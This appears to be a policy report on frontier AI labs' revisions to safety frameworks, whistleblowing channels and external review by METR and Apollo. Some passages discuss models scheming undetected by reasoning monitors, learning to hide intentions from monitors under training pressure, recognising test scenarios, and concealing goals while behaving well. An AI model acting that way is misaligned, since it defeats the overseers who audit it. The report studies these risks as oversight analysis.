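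Google DeepMind fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings but none of the six weakenings. Its six-item changelog does not explicitly describe two notable changes.

The first change concerns Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which a model is meant to reach shortly before it reaches a critical level. Under version 3.0 of the framework, if a model reached an alert threshold but still seemed far from the critical level, the company might add further assessments. Under version 3.1, its response may include "updating the alert threshold". This allows the company to replace an early-warning test that is too easy, which makes sense, but it also allows the company to raise a threshold because a model has reached it. The closest entry in the changelog is "more detail on our risk management process".

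The other concerns models that might deceive their developers. Version 2.0 had an exploratory second level for models whose scheming could escape detection even when someone monitored their reasoning. Google DeepMind had no safeguard for that level and described it as a matter for research. Version 3.1 omits the level, and it came out while OpenAI and others were finding models' reasoning harder to monitor. In the changelog, the company reported only that it had merged this area with AI research.

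### Numbers that came and went at xAI

In February 2025, xAI promised in its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) to publish an updated version within three months, but it took six. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July, scored above the ones for cyberattacks. The final *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August, omitted these thresholds. xAI had written the draft for models it was not yet developing, so the draft may never have applied to Grok 4. Even so, this is the clearest case among these frameworks of a threshold that was removed after a model had passed it.

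xAI also dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards, and a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency became a statement that it "may" do so.

By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) had two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. xAI planned to add more such thresholds, but its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, replaced both conditions with "risk acceptance criteria" that include a margin of safety but no figures.

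Removing the MASK limit probably reduced protection only slightly, because the limit was so loose, though an outsider could at least have run the test. The June version's additions include a full risk assessment at least once a year and a firmer statement that xAI will go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. But xAI decides what is acceptable and no longer defines that numerically.

Other companies also removed numbers from their frameworks. Naver, for example, had aimed to assess its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold, but removed both triggers in July 2026. It did tell readers that it was replacing the performance criterion.

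### An announced loosening at Meta

In its first framework, Meta said it would not release a model externally if its tests showed a "high" risk. In April 2026 Meta changed this to allow release with safeguards, provided it has strong additional evidence that they withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate. Meta disclosed this loosening in its changelog, which lists the measure as changing from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

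Meta had been less open a year earlier. By late March 2025 it had replaced the file containing its first framework with an edited one under the same version number. The original covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Meta removed the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that was only as capable as the best existing ones. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced in this way. Nearly all the other edits were trivial, such as corrected spelling.

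The Future of Life Institute raised Meta from sixth to fourth place in its July 2026 index and lowered xAI from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. The index covers far more than frameworks, so it only weakly supports the contrast between the two companies.

### How far to trust the percentages

A Claude model first coded all 710 entries, other runs of Claude checked the coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. No second person coded anything independently. Anthropic makes Claude and wrote two of the eight revisions in the table, which is a possible source of bias that more runs of Claude could not rule out.

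The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether the developer had announced it fully or only partly. Re-examining the disputed entries lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent and the strict rate only from 67 to 64, so the 30 per cent figure deserves less confidence than the 64. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the rates further, to 49 per cent on the strict reading and 20 per cent on the lenient.

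The finding that most changes weakened existing commitments is more robust. The share that did so stays between 67 and 78 per cent whichever company is left out. Zhu has published the texts and the codes, so readers can check individual judgements.

### What the law asks a developer to explain

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. As Zhu describes it, a large frontier developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification". Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, include with each update a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

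Both rules leave room for the kind of vagueness that Zhu measured. A company can justify changing its framework without saying exactly what it changed. Google DeepMind, for example, could give a convincing one-sentence reason for sharpening its definitions without telling readers that it had removed the doubling. The EU's changelog must also describe how the framework changed, but a line such as "adjusting the update cadence" might be enough. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but there is no sign yet of an improvement.

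Zhu also found no published justification for xAI's June 2026 revision, although xAI had declared in December that its framework complied with SB 53. The revision contained 44 material changes, so it would be hard to argue that it was not a material modification. Unless Zhu missed a justification, xAI seems not to have done what the law requires.

Legal minimums can also lead a company to weaken a voluntary standard. Microsoft's new twelve-month interval is the longest the EU code allows. The interval matters more because Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says the company expects to revise the document significantly over time.

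Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate framework for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves practices that go beyond the law to the company's Preparedness Framework. If the duty to explain revisions applies only to the legal framework, a company could loosen its voluntary policy without having to explain the change.

### Redlines

Only Anthropic publishes redlines, which are copies of the new text with every edit marked. It has done so for five of the eight revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, version 3.0. (Zhu mentions seven revisions in one place but lists eight in an appendix.)

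Zhu tested what a redline adds by comparing versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's framework. The redline marks all five material changes. Someone who read only the two prose summaries Anthropic published with it would have missed two of them on the strict reading. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and its direction. A redline would meet most of that requirement with almost no extra work for the developer.

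A redline would help only partly, because readers would still have to work out which changes matter and whether they loosen the policy. The redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy has fifteen marked passages, six of them editorial, and Anthropic never stated whether two of the five material changes made the policy stricter or looser. When a company rewrites a whole framework, as Anthropic did for version 3.0, a redline would mark nearly every line, and a list of changes would be more useful. Both make it harder for a company to loosen a threshold unnoticed, especially when the changes are small, but neither prevents the loosening.

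Anyone who has both versions of a framework can find the changes with ordinary software, so keeping old versions public matters at least as much as marking the changes. Zhu had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive and could not find three other versions. All three were earlier texts of Anthropic's compliance framework that Anthropic had removed from the site hosting it. The changelog, which is still on the site, records that Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four of the framework's categories on 2 March 2026, but without the earlier text nobody outside the company can check whether the tiers went up or down.

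## Channels for staff to report noncompliance

Anyone can compare two versions of a framework, but usually only employees can see whether the company is following the current version. They know when a team skips a test or interprets a borderline result generously, often months before an outsider could find out. A reporting channel lets them tell someone other than the manager who made the decision.

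The same people are also the most exposed to habituation. They have watched earlier models misbehave without serious consequences, and some of them wrote the analyses that cleared those models, just as the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier written analyses clearing the O-rings. According to Vaughan's history, hardly anyone at NASA was breaking a rule, so a hotline for violations would have received few reports. A channel can stop drift only if someone inside still holds to the original standard and departures from it are reportable.

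### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic first published its reporting policy in December 2025. The policy covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a review by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI. Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan, and reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president.

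On 24 March 2026 Anthropic posted a revised version, which had been available to its staff since February. The revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might violate the policy. The informal route could help counter habituation, because someone who has partly got used to a practice may be willing to ask about it but not to accuse anyone.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to these steps:

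1. An employee submits a report, anonymously or by name.
2. The employee has a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.
3. Anthropic promptly investigates, takes proportionate corrective action if it substantiates the report, and documents the report and its findings.
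4. The board gets an update every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not.
5. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board. It "may" also notify the public.

The fourth step is probably the most useful against drift. If five employees complain about the same practice in a year and an investigator dismisses each complaint, the board can still see the total. NASA's senior officials had no comparable record of Mulloy's waivers.

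The main weakness is that the officer who receives reports also oversees the policy, proposes changes to it with the chief executive, and makes the judgement calls on how to interpret it. An employee who thinks Anthropic is interpreting a threshold too loosely may therefore be complaining to the officer about the officer's own interpretation. The other recipients help, but Anthropic has not promised that the board member among them will be independent of management.

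Because public notice is optional, outsiders cannot distinguish a year without violations from one in which staff were too afraid to report them. Anthropic published four lapses in 2024, but it found them in its own compliance review, and it has no duty to publish a similar list of lapses that staff report.

The procedure also covers only breaches of the policy in force, so once Anthropic removes a commitment, staff can no longer use the procedure to report departures from it. An employee who objected in July 2026 to raising the threshold for automated research had no violation to report, because the policy allows Anthropic to amend it.

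### OpenAI and the non-disparagement agreements

OpenAI published its policy after a dispute over what its former employees could say. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2024, later told a Senate hearing that departing staff lost all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. They also had to keep the agreement secret, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In June 2024 Saunders and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn About Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which urged companies to end practices that discourage whistleblowing.

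The following month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* describes their letter as saying that OpenAI's agreements made workers give up their right to government whistleblower rewards and could have led to penalties for those who took concerns to federal regulators. A letter released by Senator Schatz's office asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to drop other terms that could penalise critics, such as limits on selling their shares.

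OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and replaced it on 12 January 2026 with a version four times as long. Under the new policy, staff are always free to report to an outside authority without notifying the company first, which addresses the central complaint to the SEC (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and to let anyone who signs such a clause disclose that it exists.

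OpenAI accepts a much wider range of safety reports than Anthropic does. Staff and contractors can report noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, as well as weak safeguards, gaps in testing or the risks of a new capability, even if nobody has broken a rule. How OpenAI must respond depends on how it classifies the report.

OpenAI treats intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report of such a violation within two business days, assigns it to an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. Other safety concerns go to the Compliance team, which asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance may then take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI says this second process is "not considered a formal investigation".

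OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, so only a deliberate breach clearly leads to an investigation. Drift is rarely deliberate, so a team that has gradually come to accept weaker evidence would more likely get a review of whether the right people took part in the decision. The launch constraint that Lawrence Mulloy imposed at NASA before the Challenger accident likewise required only a discussion.

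OpenAI also asks employees to consider whether a decision they dislike had good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate behind it. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". The advice is sensible for a research company, where people often disagree, but in Vaughan's account NASA's decisions on the O-rings also met all three conditions, or seemed to at the time.

AIWI sent OpenAI thirteen recommendations on the 2024 policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, though OpenAI had told AIWI that a revision was already under way. An earlier criticism, also made in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, was that reports went through the legal team, whose job is to defend the company. Compliance now coordinates the reports, but AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance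 is. AIWI also found no way for employees to appeal an outcome, and nothing that makes the promise against retaliation legally binding beyond what statutes already require.

### Whom California protects

California's SB 53 turns some of these promises into law. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state's attorney general or inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. According to AIWI, the law requires this channel to include monthly progress updates to the person who reported, quarterly reports to officers and directors, an annual notice of employees' rights, and a separate route for reports about senior leaders. AIWI found that OpenAI's January policy did not explicitly commit to any of these four, although OpenAI may do them in practice.

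A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, amendments narrowed both the group and the subjects it could report. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, to explain the late changes, he said he could not recall the details. His office later declined to say who had been involved. The newspaper also compared the result with other safety laws:

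| Law | Who has protection | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | Employees with responsibility for safety risks | Critical safety incidents, catastrophic danger, violations of the law |
| SB 1047, Wiener's earlier AI bill (vetoed in 2024) | Any employee, contractor, adviser or board member | Any risk of serious harm |
| Federal aviation, motor vehicle and rail laws | Any employee or contractor | Any safety hazard or violation |
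| California's health care law | Any employee, medical worker, contractor or patient | Any suspected unsafe care or condition |

Critics say SB 53 offers almost no real protection. The newspaper concluded that when no harm has yet occurred, the law protects people who report a danger only if they predict a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball".

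Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, replied that protecting too many people would invite some to use the law unfairly against companies, and that companies also had trade secrets to protect. Wiener argued that the bill broke new ground by covering dangerous practices that may not be illegal. The newspaper pointed out that other industries' laws have covered such practices for years.

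Critics somewhat overstate the limits on what staff may report. SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, not proof. It also obliges large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a covered employee who reports that the company skipped a promised test is reporting a violation, even if nobody has been hurt. But Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate frameworks for their legal duties, so this protection may not extend to breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework, which contain most of their thresholds.

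The criticism about who is protected is harder to answer. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and they and new junior staff are among the people least likely to have got used to a company's habits. SB 53 excludes all contractors and most junior staff. It also covers salary and benefits but has no provision on threats to equity like the one Saunders described. New York relies instead on an existing state law, which protects AI company employees who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

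### Europe and Washington

The EU protects a wider group. According to Longterm Wiki, the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, but whistleblower protection under the AI Act did not begin to apply until August 2026. Anyone who used the tool in the nine months between did so without that protection.

The general EU rules on whistleblowers, as described in the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, cover contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and former employees. They can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. In the same appendix, OpenAI promises not to reveal a whistleblower's identity without explicit consent unless the law requires it. AIWI could not find the same promise for staff elsewhere.

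The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act had not passed when AIWI reviewed the gaps in January 2026. One gap comes from a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act does not protect people from retaliation if they report financial wrongdoing only inside their company and not to the SEC. An employee who follows the company's advice to raise a concern internally first can therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the regulator.

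### Evidence of use

When AIWI reviewed frontier developers' reporting channels in December 2025, none had published how many reports it receives, how many it substantiates, or how often reporters face retaliation. Anthropic had informally given METR some information about use of its system, and was the first to commit publicly to monitoring it. AIWI also wrote that many employees do not learn that their company has a channel until it is too late.

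Figures from finance suggest why staff might hesitate. AIWI cites SEC data in which 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. This is partly because most whistleblowers report internally first, including 75 per cent of those with successful SEC cases in 2021. If the two sets of cases were comparable, retaliation would still be about six times as likely for people who reported internally first (95/75 divided by 5/25), but they are not strictly comparable, so the true ratio could be quite different.

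The closest thing to a public test came in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it.

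In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a leak to the press. They wrote that they had followed the norms of the time while OpenAI was still working out rules for the investigation. They warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak because conduct that was normal one month could be grounds for dismissal the next. OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

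AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) describes the three researchers as accusing OpenAI of firing them for their warnings. Their letter is more careful and does not claim legal retaliation. They also do not describe using the Integrity Line, OpenAI's anonymous channel, so the case is not direct evidence of how OpenAI treats employees who use it, though it may deter them from doing so. The policy that protects people who raise concerns also lists mishandling restricted data and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee who wants an outside expert's advice about a worrying result needs to know whether asking for it would count as raising a concern or as misconduct. The three asked OpenAI to put that distinction in writing.

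### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Stanciuc's summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should make such decisions alone.

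Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Anthropic does not seem to be suppressing dissent if a senior researcher can write this. But people can discuss a danger openly and still get used to it, as happened at NASA with the O-ring risk, which its engineers had openly recorded.

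David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson argued that OpenAI's practice of looking for problems after release and improving its safeguards in response "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

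Robinson's description closely resembles the cycle Vaughan found at NASA. Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, longer than most of its staff, which shows that long exposure does not habituate everyone.

Neither man's published complaint was mainly about a broken rule. Anthropic's channel did not cover Coxon's objection to the race itself. OpenAI's channel could have accepted Robinson's complaint, but Compliance would probably have found that the people authorized to make the decision had already made it. The resignations therefore show that two well-placed insiders had concerns a noncompliance report could not resolve, not that the channels fail at their purpose.

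By going public, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon attracted more attention than a confidential report could have. His letter drew over 100 million views within days and helped unite three senators behind a federal AI safety bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He was then due to testify before New York's city council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

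On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who leads the International AI Safety Report, urged others to follow in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The obvious objection is that the people who leave are the most likely to report a problem. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose five employees see a team skip a test. Two are worried, and each has a 50 per cent chance of reporting it. The other three each have a 5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one report is 79 per cent, but it falls to 14 per cent if the two worried employees have already resigned.

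This objection is strongest when a company is breaking its own rules and a report would make it stop. It is much weaker when the rules permit what worries people, as they did in Coxon's case. Staff can also protest together without leaving. Korbak et al. report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

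## External reviewers

In an external review, a body that the developer does not control assesses the developer's safety claims. People who work at the same company pick up from one another a sense of which results are alarming. External review is meant to bring in people who do not share that sense and may be alarmed by results the staff have stopped noticing.

An external reviewer needs direct access to the evidence, an independent income, freedom to publish, and the earlier version of the policy. A reviewer who reads only this year's policy can judge whether the company meets it, but can't tell whether it used to be stricter.

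### Anthropic's rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when two conditions hold: the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that the second condition holds. Williams and Freund objected that these conditions are narrow.

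It is still unclear whether the first condition for requiring external review has been met. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, but the announcement was about the company's overall direction, not its newest model. The review rule refers to models, so Anthropic could still argue that review is optional.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a public or private review of any Risk Report, which Anthropic must then arrange. The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can give misleading results, and their revenue and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must not hold any financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors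 also must not be related to, live with or be romantically involved with anyone who works there.

Reviewers receive the report, with only legally necessary redactions, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report, so a critical review will usually arrive after the decision it criticises. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report. Reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, but Anthropic does not have to change any decision if they disagree. They are asked to review the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, but not to compare a threshold with its earlier wording.

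About once a year, a third party also has to check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Such an auditor could have caught the late tests that Anthropic found in its own 2024 review, but would not have objected to the doubling of the interval between tests, because the policy by then set the longer interval.

### What METR found

METR has done most of the reviewing so far, on a voluntary basis. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage the company's work in ways that led to catastrophe. METR received an unredacted draft, an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and answers to a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on.

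One assumption concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing them down, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will then miss them. Anthropic first said the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This looks like an assumption that nobody inside had been made to check rather than concealment, and outsiders are best placed to catch that kind of error.

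METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic let it approach staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time its review was published. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic changed its report in response. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

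The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Opus 4.6. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised its report again, and METR then withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main remaining objection was that the model could probably recognise the artificial test scenarios, so good behaviour in them proved little.

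Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR, which had seen private details of the training, thought the changes between the two models might be too large to support that argument. METR rated the issue as minor, but it bears directly on drift, because a company that vouches for each model by its resemblance to the last one is using a moving baseline.

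### The survey of sixteen

METR's third review was the harshest. In February 2026 Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do so, even with three months of improvements to the tools around it.

Five of them had at first answered differently. Three thought such a replacement was likely within three months and two thought it was already possible, as METR had already pointed out in March. Anthropic contacted those five but not the eleven who had given the reassuring answer. It then reported that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model.

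METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found further problems. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked the same whether all sixteen people had put the chance at 45 per cent or at zero. The form also introduced the key question as being about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. One of the five had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR classed this as a significant issue in the original version of its review, and published a second version alongside it because it expected Anthropic to correct the count.

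METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. Still, the survey shows how a shared expectation can affect the evidence. The people who wrote it expected respondents to answer no, designed the form around that answer, and followed up only with those who answered yes.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it probably would have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. In March, METR also wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

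METR's reliance on the quiet period is uncomfortably close to NASA's reasoning about the O-rings. The quiet period is sounder evidence about ability, since users would probably notice a model that could replace a research team. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model hides its goals, because a model that does might behave well for months. METR did state openly how much it relied on this evidence, so readers can discount it.

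METR also published the review late, on 8 May, ten weeks after Anthropic had deleted the threshold that the survey had helped it rule out crossing. Under the previous policy, doubt about whether a threshold had been crossed counted as a crossing, so a finding that the survey proved little might have forced Anthropic to act, but by May it could no longer do so.

In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could redact confidential material or veto publication. It blocked neither review. It had METR reword one minor point in March and changed nothing in May. METR describes the veto as a feature of the pilot that it wants to remove, and even an unused veto can influence a reviewer. METR was allowed to say throughout that a review was under way, so a failure to publish would have been easy to notice.

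METR's autumn 2026 work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had far more effect, because METR had private access, could publish its disagreement and had a fixed figure to check. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says a recent report on that acceleration prompted calls for new regulation.

METR has also begun a series of reports that could supply a baseline across companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored them. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for product launches. The developers decide which of their private information METR may disclose.

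### From testing a finished model to working inside

Most outside testing used to happen in the last weeks before a release. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and two on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The testers and their work differed, so the figures are only weak evidence of a trend.

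The terms for external testers were also restrictive. OpenAI said in its response to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that testers' pre-release results were under a non-disclosure agreement or needed its approval, and that it had the final say over what went into its system cards. Four months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented such assessments as a protection against blind spots. They probably could not protect the public from a blind spot that OpenAI chose not to disclose.

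The attack on Hugging Face changed the argument about external testing. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, pointed out that testing a finished model could not have caught the attack, because it arose much earlier in development. The paper added that many risks lie in a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders cannot test those procedures by querying the model.

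In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic started with METR, which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI wants them to look at models during training and internal use, well before the usual release tests.

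The table compares one team at each company. It draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months |
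| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records, and some researchers |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Two reports, which must state what Apollo could not assess |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

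Among OpenAI's other assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. He welcomes the programme, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised.

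Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four external assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. By 4 December, Nightingale's researchers were warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

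Under another term, Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This matters a great deal for drift, because an outsider would most likely hear "we used to stop for this" in conversation, and it would be hard to prove from a log. As a safeguard, Apollo can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something and explain how it affects Apollo's conclusions. NASA's reviewers never had to do this when a warning disappeared from the charts.

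### Who chooses the reviewers

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges argues that METR is too small, too close to the people it reviews, and dependent on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

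There is some evidence that external reviewers can be independent of the companies they review. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, yet Anthropic gave it wider access in October. METR also disputed the company's position on the research threshold that autumn. Anthropic's conflict rules exclude the closest relationships, though not friendships or shared offices. But companies can still end a reviewer's access. A reviewer who knows this may soften a finding without noticing, and a company that wants to stop hearing bad news can let a four-month pilot lapse.

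Funding raises a similar problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. This could ease the shortage of qualified people, which is evident from METR's working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has more to lose from alarming findings than a nonprofit does.

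OpenAI has also tried to shape what reviewers do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's seven principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is standard practice for security flaws, because criminals could exploit them, but it makes little sense for a finding that a company has loosened a threshold, since the delay mainly helps the company release the model first.

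A reviewer who is given closer access, such as a desk inside Anthropic for a year, will learn what the staff regard as normal and may stop objecting to it, as Vaughan warned of newcomers. Short terms protect against this but make slow change harder to notice. A developer could avoid both problems by rotating reviewers while keeping the same tests and records.

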